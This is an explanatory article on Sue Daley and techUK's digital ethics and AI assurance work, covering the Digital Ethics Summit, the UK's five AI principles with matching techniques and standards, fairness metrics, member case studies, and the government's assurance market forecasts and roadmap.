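# Sue Daley's work on digital ethics, AI assurance and trustworthy AI at techUK

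## Sue Daley, techUK and the Digital Ethics Summit

Sue Daley is Director of Technology and Innovation at techUK, the trade association of the British technology industry. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Katherine Holden, who then led techUK's AI work, said it had around 1,000 member companies, about two-thirds of them small or medium-sized. techUK now has more than 1,100 members.

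Daley joined techUK in January 2015. According to her biography on techUK's *Our Team* page, she previously ran government relations for the UK and Ireland at the security software company Symantec, and before that she advised on policy at the Confederation of British Industry. She has therefore spent much of her career representing business to government, which is useful context for her views on ethics. Her programmes at techUK cover AI, cloud computing, data, quantum technology, semiconductors, digital identity and digital ethics. Her outside roles include seats on the Digital Strategic Advisory Group of BSI, the British Standards Institution, and on the Bank of England's AI Consortium.

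Tess Buckley, techUK's Senior Programme Manager for Digital Ethics and AI Safety, manages the digital ethics programme. Part of the work takes place in a members-only working group, which techUK describes as a forum for members to "shape and influence the current digital ethics debate". Some of techUK's publications in this area carry Daley's name, while others carry a colleague's name or none. Write-ups of events mostly report what speakers said without identifying who said what. A view in a techUK publication is therefore not necessarily Daley's.

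### Ethics, assurance, standards and trust

Digital ethics is the study and practice of deciding how data and digital technology should be built and used. *Margot James' speech at techUK's Digital Ethics Summit*, given in 2018 when she was Minister for Digital, includes some typical questions: how companies use data to target products, what they infer about people's preferences and characteristics, and what part algorithms play in decisions.

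AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. For instance, a bank that has bought a system for scoring loan applications might test whether the system turns down one group of applicants more often than another with similar finances, then show the results to its regulator. A standard is an agreed, published specification or guideline that organisations can follow, such as those of the international bodies ISO and IEC. Standards matter to assurance because they give testers shared criteria to test against, so that their results can be compared.

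People in this field talk constantly about trust but often mean different things by it. A passenger who boards a plane without worrying trusts it, but whether the plane is trustworthy depends on its engines, maintenance and crew. People can fear a safe plane, or board an unsafe one because nobody warned them. Trust is justified when it rests on good evidence that the thing is trustworthy. Hardly any passengers inspect an engine, so they have to rely on evidence from others. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body on data and AI, told the Communications and Digital Committee that people trust planes to stay in the sky because the country properly equips and empowers the Civil Aviation Authority.

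techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) calls AI assurance "the infrastructure of justified trust". The comparison with aviation makes assurance seem somewhat stronger than it is, because the Civil Aviation Authority can ground a plane. Birtwistle was using the aviation example to argue for well-equipped institutions backed by effective regulation.

### The first Summit

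The Digital Ethics Summit is techUK's annual conference on these questions. In *The fifth techUK Digital Ethics Summit* (2021), Daley recalled how it started. By 2017, she wrote, it was clear that AI and other data-driven technologies would quickly change how people live and work. They could do a great deal of good if companies applied them with purpose, but the country might miss that chance if companies applied them casually. People broadly agreed that digital ethics was the way to avoid this, but it was much less clear what digital ethics meant in practice, whether the UK had the capability and capacity for it, and what sort of institutions it needed.

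techUK called the first Summit in December 2017 to bring business, academia, government and the third sector together on those questions. Its partners included two national academies (the Royal Society and the British Academy), the Royal Statistical Society, the Open Data Institute, and two funders of research, the Nuffield Foundation and the Wellcome Trust. The organisers had booked a room for seventy. More than three hundred people registered, and techUK had to find a much bigger room, which Daley remembered as a good problem to have in hindsight, though not one that helped her blood pressure.

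She called the event a landmark, citing mainly two announcements. The government's digital department spoke about the launch of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a new body to advise ministers, and the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, announced the creation of the Ada Lovelace Institute.

The documents from the time are a little less tidy. The government had already announced the Centre in the Autumn Budget, shortly before the Summit. As for the institute, Gardam (2017), in *Social well-being and data ethics*, the text of the speech that the Nuffield Foundation's chief executive gave on the day, set out a proposal for a "Convention on Data Ethics and Artificial Intelligence" and told the audience that its final name was still open. (By coincidence or otherwise, Denham (2017), in *TechUK Data Ethics Summit*, opened her own speech, as Information Commissioner,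 with the story of a clever little girl called Ada.)

Gardam's speech also gave the fullest answer from that first day to Daley's question about institutions. He divided the work into three spheres. The first was regulation, where the Information Commissioner's Office already dealt with privacy and consent. The second was wider oversight, which the new Centre would provide from inside government. The third had to be independent of government, because some lawful uses of data can still do widespread harm or unsettle democratic norms, and somebody needed the time to investigate them before they became urgent. His partial model was the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which has no formal powers and gets its influence from its independence and the quality of its inquiries. He also wanted codes of behaviour that were "deserving of trust", which is trustworthiness in the sense above. The aim was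 to earn public confidence, and a campaign to raise it would not have been enough.

### From principles to practice, repeatedly

Five years later, Daley (2022) wrote in *Digital Ethics Summit 2022* that people had first come together "to form principles for responsible technology" and were now meeting to see how far industry, policymakers and regulators had put such principles into effect. She acknowledged that ethical questions rarely have straightforward answers and that many priorities and interests compete in each decision, and she treated sticking with ethics when it gets difficult as the measure of commitment. Hence that year's theme, "Staying the course". The programme was to cover past mistakes, safety in the metaverse and AI "sentience". That summer Daley had chaired a panel with the computer scientist Stuart Russell on whether AI engineering is really an ethics job. This question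 also reflected the shift from principles to practice, because if it is, ethics is part of the work of the people who write the code.

techUK had described this move to practice before 2022, however. In March 2018, Antony Walker, its deputy chief executive, praised the Ada Lovelace Institute as a sign that the UK was "moving on from talking about ethics to taking practical action". In *Digital Ethics Summit 2019* (2019), techUK described that year's event as a check on twelve months of progress in turning principles into action. Daley wrote of "operationalising ethics" in 2021. techUK announced the same shift four times in five years, most likely because the shift is hard to complete, though it is also a safe conference theme because nobody opposes it. techUK did produce practical material, including a paper, *Ethics in Action*, that matched assurance methods to the government's principles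 for AI.

### Changing words

In its summary of Walker's opening remarks at the ninth Summit, on 3 December 2025, techUK's *Unpacking the Digital Ethics Summit 2025* (2025) lists three "semantic shifts": from ethics to assurance, from safety to security, and from principles to compliance. The government had given a prominent example of the second by renaming its AI Safety Institute, which tests the most advanced models, the AI Security Institute.

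One panel, "Just Semantics or a New Focus?", discussed that second shift. According to techUK, the panellists mostly saw it as semantic. They argued that the work had not fundamentally changed and that international summits on AI safety had been discussing cyber attacks and weapons all along. Speakers from the renamed institute said that new capabilities and the pace of adoption drive their work far more than terminology does. These speakers were well placed to know, but they also had an obvious reason to stress continuity.

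The same panel also agreed that the two words draw attention to different problems. "Safety" makes policy people think of existential risk, while "security" makes them think of concrete threats such as attacks on infrastructure, which helps decision-makers to act. But "security" also risks "abstracting human impact". Talk of safety keeps attention on how errors affect real people, which the panel thought especially important now that far more people use these systems than developers ever tested them on. If the two words lead officials to notice different harms, the choice between them affects what gets done. This finding seems more important than the panel's first, that the change is mainly semantic, and it's hard to see how both can be right.

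No panel asked the same question about the first shift, from ethics to assurance, which arguably matters more for Daley's programme. Assurance checks a system against criteria, while ethics includes debate over what those criteria should be and whether anyone should build the system at all. Rumman Chowdhury, who works on the testing and evaluation of AI, came close to raising this at the same Summit when she observed that whoever defines an evaluation in effect defines what success means.

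### Did techUK call for these institutions?

*Digital Ethics Summit 2026* (2026), techUK's announcement of the tenth Summit, states that UK institutions "we called for" now exist, and names the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Security Institute and the AI Assurance Consortium. It isn't entirely clear who "we" are. The preceding sentence is about the whole digital ethics community, and if "we" means that community, the claim is easy to accept and gives techUK no particular credit. The claim is much truer of some of the three bodies than of others if "we" means techUK.

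There is good evidence that Daley wanted a body of this general kind before the first Summit. In April 2016, when she was techUK's Head of Cloud, Big Data and Analytics, the government backed a "Council of Data Ethics" within the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. In a statement that techUK published, Daley welcomed it as a chance to establish an independent body on the legal, social and ethical issues that big data raises, and argued that neither government, industry nor academia could tackle them alone. The proposal was somebody else's, but techUK may have contributed to it, since it had given written and oral evidence to the parliamentary inquiry behind it.

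The claim holds up well for the Ada Lovelace Institute. Weeks before the first Summit, the Nuffield Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017) listed techUK among the organisations helping the foundation to plan the Convention. In his speech, Gardam named techUK as one of eight such partners and borrowed an idea from one of its consultation responses, that people should be able to audit, challenge and understand the decisions machines make. Walker sat on Nuffield's advisory board on data ethics. When the foundation launched the £5 million institute under its present name in March 2018, techUK (2018) described it as "first discussed" at the Summit. That can't be quite right, because Nuffield had published the plan the previous November. techUK was one of several organisations that helped to design the institute, and the Summit gave the plan an audience.

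The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which featured strongly in Daley's memories of 2017, is not on the 2026 list. Others have a better claim to credit for the Centre. The British Academy pointed out after the Budget that in June 2017 it and the Royal Society had called for a national body to steward data governance, and the Nuffield Foundation gave their recommendation part of the credit. Daley supported the Centre once it existed, and techUK (2018) quoted her in May 2018 on its "vital role". The government later renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. In its 2026 announcement, techUK acknowledges that some bodies and initiatives have ended, possibly leaving gaps, but does not name any of them.

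The AI Security Institute is the weak case. According to Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from the then technology secretary, the Prime Minister announced it on 26 October 2023. Nine days earlier, Holden had appeared before the Lords committee for techUK and pressed for a different new body, a central function independent of ministers that would keep the many existing regulators consistent with one another. On 2 November the government explained in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institute would put the government's Frontier AI Taskforce on a permanent footing. techUK's chief executive, Julian David, welcomed the institute in the same announcement, as did the heads of several AI companies. Three weeks later Holden (2023) wrote in *Beyond the AI Safety Summit* that techUK most urgently wanted a timetable for the government's AI White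 Paper, more detail on the central function, and money for regulators.

techUK could still have called for such an institute earlier. It co-hosted a roundtable on frontier AI safety with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) on the day Holden gave evidence, and it was an official partner in the government's consultations before the Bletchley Park summit. But the government's account of those consultations, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), records no participant asking for such an institute. On the public record, techUK welcomed the institute after the government had decided to create it.

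In April 2025, techUK's *Mapping the Responsible AI Profession* described a field without clear roles, career paths or agreed training. Five months later, DSIT committed to a consortium to deal with much the same problems. The AI Assurance Consortium launched in June 2026 to set professional expectations for people who do assurance, and techUK now leads its Industry Advisory Group.

### Who attends and who pays

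The Summit draws ministers, regulators, civil servants, think tanks, academics, journalists and people from industry. techUK's sponsorship brochure, *Digital Ethics Summit 2025 Sponsorship Opportunities*, gives a figure of 250 delegates for 2024. It offered headline sponsors a ten-minute keynote, a seat on a main-stage panel and a chance to help shape the agenda for £20,000 plus VAT. For £15,000, sponsors could have a main-stage panel seat and help design one of the smaller sessions. For £6,000, they could have only the panel seat.

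In 2019 the summit's sponsors were Microsoft, Intel, Visa, Splunk and QuantumBlack. In 2025, according to techUK's *Summit Round-Up* (2025), they were the law firm Clifford Chance, at the £15,000 "silver" level, and Kainos, Advai, Synoptix and KPMG as speaking sponsors. Phillip Souta, Clifford Chance's director of tech policy, sat on the panel about safety and security. Advai sells tools and services for assuring and monitoring AI systems. The change from companies that mostly make or run technology towards companies that advise on it and check it matches the change in vocabulary from ethics to assurance, though two years are too few to establish a trend.

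Paid seats don't show that sponsors decided any panel's conclusions, and the unpaid side of the programme has some independence. The 2025 partners included the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which has disagreed with techUK in front of Parliament. In 2023, Holden told the Lords committee that leaving AI to existing regulators was the right approach if they had enough money and expertise. Birtwistle replied that the Ada Lovelace Institute's research strongly indicated that the conditions for its success were not in place.

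## How assurance techniques and standards put ethical principles into practice

The approach that Holden and Birtwistle disagreed about comes from the AI White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which the UK government published in March 2023. The government wrote five principles and expected existing regulators to apply them in their own fields, using the powers they already had, rather than creating a new regulator for AI. The principles had no legal force of their own, though the government expected to want to give regulators a duty to take account of them later.

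The table sets out the five principles, each with a technique and a standard that techUK's *Ethics in Action* (2024) suggests for it.

| Principle | What it requires | A technique | A standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | The system works securely and reliably throughout its life, and people keep assessing and managing its risks | Adversarial testing | ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks |
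| Appropriate transparency and explainability | People can find out when and how an organisation uses AI, and can understand its decisions in a degree of detail that matches the risk | Model cards | IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems |
| Fairness | The system does not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes | Fairness metrics | ISO/IEC TR 24027, on bias |
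| Accountability and governance | Someone oversees the system effectively, and it is clear who answers for what | Impact assessment | ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems |
| Contestability and redress | People can contest an AI decision that harms them or could do so | Human review | None |

### The gap between principles and practice

In her foreword to techUK's *Ethics in Action*, Daley wrote that people sometimes see regulatory principles as abstract and industry practice as concrete, and that the paper aimed to bridge the two. In the paper's announcement, she called this divide a "conceptual gap". Companies have to interpret broad principles in particular contexts, apply them consistently across projects, balance ethics with innovation and keep up with the technology. They are also short of qualified people to use the tools.

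That name describes only some of the items on her list. Working out what fairness requires of a recruitment system is a conceptual problem, but a company could solve it and still have nobody who can test whether the system is fair.

In her foreword, Daley also made the stronger claim that industry is already putting the principles into practice. The evidence for that claim has to come from the paper's case studies.

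(The foreword has two dates wrong. It places the White Paper in 2024, and it gives 2 February 2025 as the day the EU's AI Act would enter into force. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission's *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024). The February date is when its first rules began to apply, as the European Commission's *First rules of the Artificial Intelligence Act are now applicable* (2025) explains. Neither slip affects the argument.)

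### How the method works

In the paper, a principle states what outcome people want from an AI system, while techniques and standards are ways to show whether the system has achieved it. techUK took this almost word for word from the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the advisory body whose launch Daley remembered from 2017. The CDEI had published it in *From principles to practice* (2023).

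The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) illustrates assurance with an imaginary company that has trained a system to sift job applicants. An outside auditor agrees the scope of a bias audit with the company's staff, gets access to the data and the system, and measures which candidates pass. The audit finds that the model favours people who live in a certain area. The developers did not design it to use ethnicity, age or disability, but home addresses can correlate with all of them. The auditor reports this and helps the developers correct it.

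The guide describes five other techniques besides the bias audit. A risk assessment looks for what could go wrong, and an impact assessment considers wider effects, such as those on equality and the environment. A compliance audit checks an organisation against rules and policies, and a conformity assessment checks a product or system against set requirements. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a specification. The government recommends qualitative methods, such as workshops and questionnaires, where the risks are uncertain, and numerical methods for things that can be measured objectively. It also warns that no single technique will ever be enough, so organisations need to combine several, and use more when the stakes are higher.

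Standards supply the shared criteria for these techniques. According to the guide, "without standards we have advice, not assurance". In the White Paper, the government proposed that regulators encourage standards in three layers, starting with general standards on managing AI and its risks, then standards on particular issues such as bias, and finally standards for individual sectors.

### Techniques and standards for each principle

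Adversarial testing means trying to fool or break a system to find its weak points. Someone testing a loan-scoring model might change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of an applicant's job title, and see whether the score jumps. Such testing can reveal faults but can't show that none remain. Formal verification can give firmer assurance, but only about the properties written into the specification. So people first have to work out what might go wrong. Kainos, an IT company, did this for a Ministry of Defence AI programme through workshops on ethics and harm led by a data ethicist. The teams considered, for instance, what would happen if someone used a system in a setting it wasn't built for, and their answers typically shaped the later tests.

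For transparency, techUK recommends model cards, which are short documents that record what a model is for, how well it performs and what its limits are. A system card does the same for the whole product around the model. Other techniques try to explain single decisions. SHAP, for example, estimates how much each piece of information about an applicant raised or lowered the score. The government conceded in the White Paper that nobody can always explain an AI system's logic in a way people understand, which is partly why the principle includes the word "appropriate".

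ISO/IEC 42001, the main standard for accountability, covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes it uses to govern its AI. An independent body can assess the organisation against the standard. A good result is evidence that the organisation is well run, but a well-run organisation can still build a biased model, so the model itself still needs to be tested.

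Accountability is harder when one company builds a system and another uses it. Trilateral Research, which makes a system to help protect children at risk of exploitation, divides responsibility in its licensing contract. Trilateral takes responsibility for finding and reducing bias in the data. Its clients have to look for bias in how they use the system, keep assessing its output and explain to the people affected how it informed a decision.

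The fifth principle has the least support. techUK suggests that a person review important decisions before they become final and that companies handle complaints about AI separately from ordinary customer service. It also suggests that companies offer "algorithmic recourse", which means telling people what they would need to change to get a different decision. For example, a rejected borrower might learn that a smaller loan would have been approved. techUK points out that all of this depends on transparency, because people can't challenge a decision if they don't know the reasons for it.

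techUK lists no standard for contestability. Under the government's test, a company that asks whether its appeals process is good enough can therefore get advice but not assurance. The White Paper also created no new rights or routes to redress. Data protection law partly covers contestability and redress, and new provisions on automated decisions were in force by February 2026, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

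### Why a metric can't settle what is fair

Fairness seems the easiest principle to test because it can be measured. techUK counts more than twenty fairness metrics and names three. Demographic parity means accepting the same share of each group. Equal opportunity means accepting the same share of the qualified people in each group. Equalised odds also requires accepting the same share of the unqualified people in each group. techUK notes that metrics can be "in tension with each other" but doesn't show how, so an invented example follows.

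Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 are creditworthy in the first group and 30 in the second. If the lender can identify the creditworthy applicants perfectly, it can give loans to all of them and to no one else in both groups, which satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds. But it then accepts 60% of the first group and 30% of the second, so it fails demographic parity badly.

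Now suppose the lender still makes 90 loans but accepts 45 people from each group, so the acceptance rates match. Even if it chooses the best applicants, it has to turn away 15 creditworthy people in the first group and lend to 15 people in the second who are not creditworthy. Creditworthy applicants now have a 75% chance of a loan in the first group and a 100% chance in the second.

A better algorithm wouldn't help. Let *t* be the share of creditworthy people the lender accepts and *f* the share of everyone else it accepts. Equalised odds requires both to be the same across groups. The lender therefore accepts 0.6*t* + 0.4*f* of the first group and 0.3*t* + 0.7*f* of the second. The difference is 0.3(*t* − *f*), which is zero only if *t* equals *f*. In that case creditworthy people are no more likely to be accepted than anyone else, so the lender's decisions are no better than choosing at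 random.

Each policy can reasonably be defended. Accepting exactly the creditworthy applicants treats people according to whether they can repay, and it doesn't give anyone a loan they are likely to default on. But if the gap between 60 and 30 exists because past discrimination kept the second group in worse-paid work, a lender that takes the gap as given passes that disadvantage on. techUK discusses this kind of historical bias and suggests adjusting the training data to give underrepresented groups more weight, but somebody still has to decide how much weight to add.

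A metric can therefore measure fairness only after someone has chosen what fairness means. In the White Paper, the government left that choice to companies and regulators, telling them to consider definitions "appropriate to a system's use". The government's guide lists the questions a bias audit has to answer, including whether some bias is acceptable, and refers readers to ISO/IEC TR 24027 and a related document. TR 24027, which techUK describes as guidance, can help a lender think through whether some bias is acceptable, but the lender or its regulator still has to decide.

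Testing for fairness also requires data that an organisation may not have. The government noted that an algorithm's fairness may be hard to assess without sensitive personal data about the people it affects, so testing for fairness can conflict with privacy. Sopra Steria, a consultancy, faced a similar problem when it helped a start-up develop AI for MRI scans. The project team hadn't considered ethnicity as a possible source of bias because the scans show internal organs. After an ethics review, the team agreed to record the gender, age and ethnicity of trial participants. Later that year, according to techUK, medical journals reported ethnic and gender bias in some MRI datasets and the AI built on them.

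### Two case studies

GreenhouseAI works with a British financial services company that holds data on more than 30 million adults. The company requires a "License to Operate" for its AI models, a document based on the idea of a model card. Staff start to compile it once they judge a model viable for production, and software gathers much of the information. It covers the model's details, intended use, performance, training and production data, ethical considerations, and caveats. Staff update it when they retrain the model.

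Each distinct use of a model needs its own licence, even if the model derives from an earlier one. This is sensible because a model that predicts well who will answer an advertisement may predict badly who will repay a loan, and its old performance figures would mislead anyone who relied on them for the new use. The company wants anyone to be able to understand a model and its ethical limits, even after the whole original team has left.

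It is less clear that the document works as a licence, because techUK doesn't report who grants it, what results a model has to achieve, or whether the company has ever refused a licence. The document's readers also seem to be mainly the company's own staff. Under the White Paper's transparency principle, the people a system affects should also be able to get enough information to enforce their rights, but techUK mentions nothing that those 30 million adults can read.

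VE3's case study is about contestability. VE3, a technology company, worked with a global financial services provider on a system in which people review AI decisions before they become final, particularly decisions such as loan approvals. The two companies also set up an "AI Decision Review Portal" where employees and others can contest a decision. When the system wrongly classed several applicants as high-risk, they used the portal to submit more context, which prompted a review. VE3 also runs regular bias audits with internal teams and outside stakeholders.

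The portal evidently caught some mistakes. But if people already reviewed important decisions before they became final, it would be useful to know whether the reviewers had missed these mistakes or hadn't yet seen them. techUK doesn't say how many "several" is, how many complaints succeeded or how long they took. A portal also finds only the errors that people report, so it misses applicants who don't know that a machine scored them or who go to another lender. To find out how many people the system misjudged, someone would have to check a sample of all its decisions, including those nobody contested.

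The paper's seven case studies have the same gaps. techUK thanks its Digital Ethics Working Group for contributing them, so companies are largely describing their own work, and all seven are success stories. None gives an error rate before and after a company adopted a technique. MeVitae, which makes recruitment software, comes closest to an outside check because it invited the Information Commissioner's Office to audit its AI practices. techUK reports that the regulator modelled an audit process on MeVitae's work, but not what the audit found. MeVitae also holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an information security standard that doesn't test whether software treats candidates fairly.

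techUK offers the examples as illustrations, and a company new to the subject could learn a good deal from them. They support Daley's claim that some companies have turned the principles into procedures, but they are weak evidence that the procedures made AI safer or fairer.

techUK extended the approach in October 2025, when Buckley and Daniels (2025), in *Ethics in Action*, applied the same five principles to immersive technology such as virtual and augmented reality. PwC and Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, were partners in the report. The argument for reusing the principles, in the launch text for techUK's *Ethics in Action* (2025), is that AI and immersive hardware are converging, and that one framework spares companies a new set of principles for each technology. Member companies again supplied all the examples. In the press release, techUK (2025) quoted Daley's hope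 that the report would make ethical principles "more accessible and actionable", and acknowledged that immersive technologies still need specific guidance of their own. The principles were general enough to carry over to a new technology, and for the same reason they left much of the practical detail unsettled.

### The government's tools, and one it dropped

techUK also helped the government with tools of its own. In June 2023 CDEI launched the Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques, a public collection of case studies, and it produced the first version with techUK. The reason was that companies had told CDEI they often didn't know which techniques existed or how to apply them, even when they wanted to assure their systems. The two organisations held a launch event together, which techUK's *Event Round-Up* (2023) describes.

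The law firm Burges Salmon counted fourteen case studies at the launch, and by June 2026 the government website's index page, *Document type*, listed 75 entries. The Portfolio helps buyers see what is on offer, but CDEI made clear that including a case study does not mean the government endorses the technique or the company behind it. The growth in entries shows that more organisations want to describe their methods, but it is little evidence of how well those methods work.

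*Introduction to AI assurance* followed in February 2024. Four days later, Buckley (2024) summarised it for techUK's members in *Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA) Launches Introduction to AI Assurance*.

DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2024) describes the third tool as a questionnaire drawn from three international frameworks and meant mainly for small companies and start-ups. A company would answer questions about how it managed AI, and the final version of the tool would rate each area and recommend improvements. It would not test the company's products or give it a certificate. The questionnaire was voluntary, but DSIT was considering whether to require companies that sell AI to the government to complete it.

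techUK's members tried a draft in September 2024. Buckley (2024), in *TechUK Hosts Workshop with the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, reported that some were impressed by how it reduced several frameworks to short prompts that called for evidence. Members also wondered who in a company should answer the questions, and some wanted clearer lines of accountability. When the public consultation opened that November, techUK planned to discuss a formal response with members, according to techUK's *DSIT Secretary of State Announces RTA AI Assurance Initiative* (2024). In 2025 techUK advertised another workshop, at which DSIT would present the consultation feedback and try out revisions.

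On 6 February 2026, DSIT announced in its consultation response, *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026), that it would not publish AI Management Essentials and so would not require government suppliers to use it. Respondents called the tool valuable in the vast majority of the 65 responses, but DSIT accepted that its scope was too broad, since one set of questions had to serve companies of every size, whether they built AI or bought it. Some questions were too technical for small firms. Others were hard for firms that buy AI, because they often can't see what data the supplier trained the system on.

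Respondents overwhelmingly agreed that a procurement requirement would give companies a strong incentive to manage AI well. Most also thought it could harm competition, because small suppliers would struggle more with the paperwork than large ones. Some pointed out that the government would need to audit the answers, since companies would be assessing themselves. Respondents suggested easing the burden on small firms through measures such as lighter requirements for smaller contracts and a gradual introduction, so DSIT had alternatives to dropping the tool. It chose to plan narrower guidance for small and medium-sized companies that use AI, but gave no date.

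## Building an AI assurance market and profession

AI Management Essentials would have helped companies assess themselves. Companies that lack the skills to do this, or want someone else to vouch for their systems, can buy assurance instead. According to DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), an estimated 524 firms supplied it in the UK, employing about 12,572 people and generating £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of their output minus the cost of the goods and services used to produce it).

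Only 84 of these firms specialise in assurance. Another 225 develop AI, 182 are diversified firms, and 33 are AI users that do the work in-house. AI developers are important buyers of assurance as well as the largest group of suppliers. DSIT suggested that so many developers supply assurance because they can see how their models were built and tested, while outsiders often can't. The independent part of the market is probably much smaller than the headline figure. Specialists account for about £0.36 billion, though some diversified firms presumably check other companies' systems too.

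Suppliers sell advice and training on setting up assurance, and technical tools for testing systems. The DRCF, a forum of British regulators, interviewed providers in 2024 and found services ranging from light advice to checks of a system's whole life cycle. Specialist suppliers' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where companies were already used to having their work checked. DSIT found that most buyers want assurance to protect their reputation.

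### Why buyers can't easily judge quality

A bank often pays for a bias audit because it can't do the audit itself, which also makes it a poor judge of the result. If the auditor reports no bias, the bank can't easily tell whether its system is fair or the auditor didn't look hard. A careful auditor will therefore have trouble justifying a higher fee than a careless one charges.

Economists call this an information asymmetry. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, Frontier Economics' summary of its work for DSIT, lists it as one of four market failures. Another is that some of the benefits of assurance go to people who don't pay for it. Loan applicants gain from a fairer scoring system but don't help pay for the audit, so banks are likely to buy less auditing than would be best for everyone. The other two are uncertainty about the AI market and a failure to coordinate.

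Buyers have no trusted quality mark to rely on either. Certificates in AI assurance exist, but in 2025 DSIT said their quality was hard to establish and that no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, issued any. DSIT also cited World Privacy Forum research which found that 38% of the AI governance tools it assessed mention, recommend or incorporate problematic metrics. DSIT repeated the figure a year later without making clear that some of these tools might only mention such metrics, which is much less serious than using them.

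Many buyers don't know AI assurance methods well. In DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders, 98% were familiar with risk assessments but only 62% with bias audits and 35% with red teaming, a form of adversarial testing.

### The two forecasts

In November 2024, techUK (2024) wrote that the AI assurance market could grow six-fold in a decade to over £6.5 billion "if market barriers are addressed". By June 2026, techUK was quoting a potential of nearly £19 billion by 2035. Both figures come from the government and start from the same baseline of £1.01 billion.

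Frontier Economics calculated the lower figure, £6.53 billion, by assuming that the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years. It thought the market could reach that size even if many of the current barriers persist, which is nearly the opposite of techUK's condition. techUK's reading is partly understandable, because DSIT's own report is inconsistent. The main text follows Frontier, but the minister wrote in the foreword that the market could pass £6.53 billion "if action is taken".

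The higher figure appeared ten months later in DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which gives it as over £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country deals with the barriers to widespread AI adoption. Wider adoption would mean more AI to assure. The minister told Parliament the same day, in a statement published as DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), that the figure was "as much as £18.8 billion", which makes it a maximum instead of a minimum. Neither document shows the calculation.

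The market would have to grow by about 18.5% a year to get from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £6.53 billion in 2035, and by about 30% a year to reach £18.8 billion. The forecast nearly tripled because DSIT replaced a continuation of the recent trend with a scenario in which AI adoption goes well. The lower forecast is better supported because its method is public, though it still assumes that a young market can keep up its early pace for another decade. In June 2026 techUK attached the vague condition "if the right conditions are created" to the higher figure, and its *One year on* (2026), an announcement for an event that September, gives the figure without any condition.

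### The people who do the work

techUK's *Mapping the Responsible AI Profession* describes unclear roles, missing career paths and a lack of standard training for responsible AI practitioners, the people whose job is to see that an organisation builds or uses AI responsibly. MLex's news summary, *Lack of clarity on role of responsible AI pros poses risk* (2025), describes the career problem slightly differently, as organisations not understanding where to place these people. techUK warned that the confusion could expose companies to regulatory risk.

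The paper came out of the skills work of techUK's Digital Ethics Working Group, so it mostly reflects the problem as member companies see it. Other research supports it, at least on skills. In *Going pro*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and experts for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy organisation. The interviewees agreed that assurance requires technical, legal and risk management knowledge, but disagreed about how much of each and how to apply it. DSIT's research with the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance firms train AI auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and not very practical.

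In-house practitioners help manage a company's risks, while outside auditors verify what the company says about those risks. Groves and colleagues point out that a certificate designed for one group may not suit the other. techUK and the Ada Lovelace Institute brought both groups together at an invitation-only workshop on what an AI assurance profession might look like.

### The government's Roadmap

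DSIT had promised a roadmap for third-party assurance by the end of 2024 and published it on 3 September 2025. Besides the unclear quality of services, DSIT identified three barriers. Assurance firms struggle to hire people with the right mix of skills. They also struggle to get information from clients, who may want to protect commercial secrets or may not realise how risky their systems are. New kinds of AI need new tests, but investors have little incentive to pay to develop them.

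DSIT considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance. A professional body could certify or register individual assurers, as other bodies do for lawyers and dentists. A certification scheme could cover a particular process, such as a firm's method for bias audits. Or UKAS could accredit whole firms after checking that they are competent and impartial. DSIT did not consider certifying AI products themselves.

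DSIT decided to start with people. Accreditation and process certification both depend on technical standards, too few of which existed. Process certification can also be slow and expensive. DSIT cited a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of technology products, in which approval took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the cost. Assurers also often tailor their work to each client, which makes it hard to certify as a fixed process. DSIT worried that certifying processes now could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist.

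The same worry applies to certifying people. Certification requires deciding what a competent assurer knows, and DSIT admitted that the right combination of skills was unclear. It planned for a consortium to write a code of ethics and a skills framework first. Certificates would come later, probably starting with auditors, whose work is relatively mature. DSIT thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body straight away. This order seems reasonable, but it doesn't yet help buyers choose an assurer.

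The Roadmap also included an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to find and deal with the risks of highly capable AI. The fund is much larger than the Fairness Innovation Challenge, an earlier DSIT competition that gave four teams a little over £500,000 between them. DSIT planned to open the first round in spring 2026, but techUK's September 2026 announcement still asked what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", so the opening was apparently delayed.

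*Department for Science, Technology and Innovation Launches Trusted third-party AI Assurance roadmap* (techUK, 2025) closes with a statement signed by Daley welcoming the roadmap. She supported building on existing expertise and aligning with international standards, while leaving room for different uses of AI. She offered techUK's help in developing an "inclusive, commercially viable" assurance ecosystem. She did not say how assurers would stay independent of the companies that pay them.

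### Five sectors

techUK's *A Maturing AI Assurance Ecosystem* (December 2025) looks at how organisations already use assurance. It draws on five events techUK held in June 2025, on justice and emergency services, financial services, health and social care, education, and defence.

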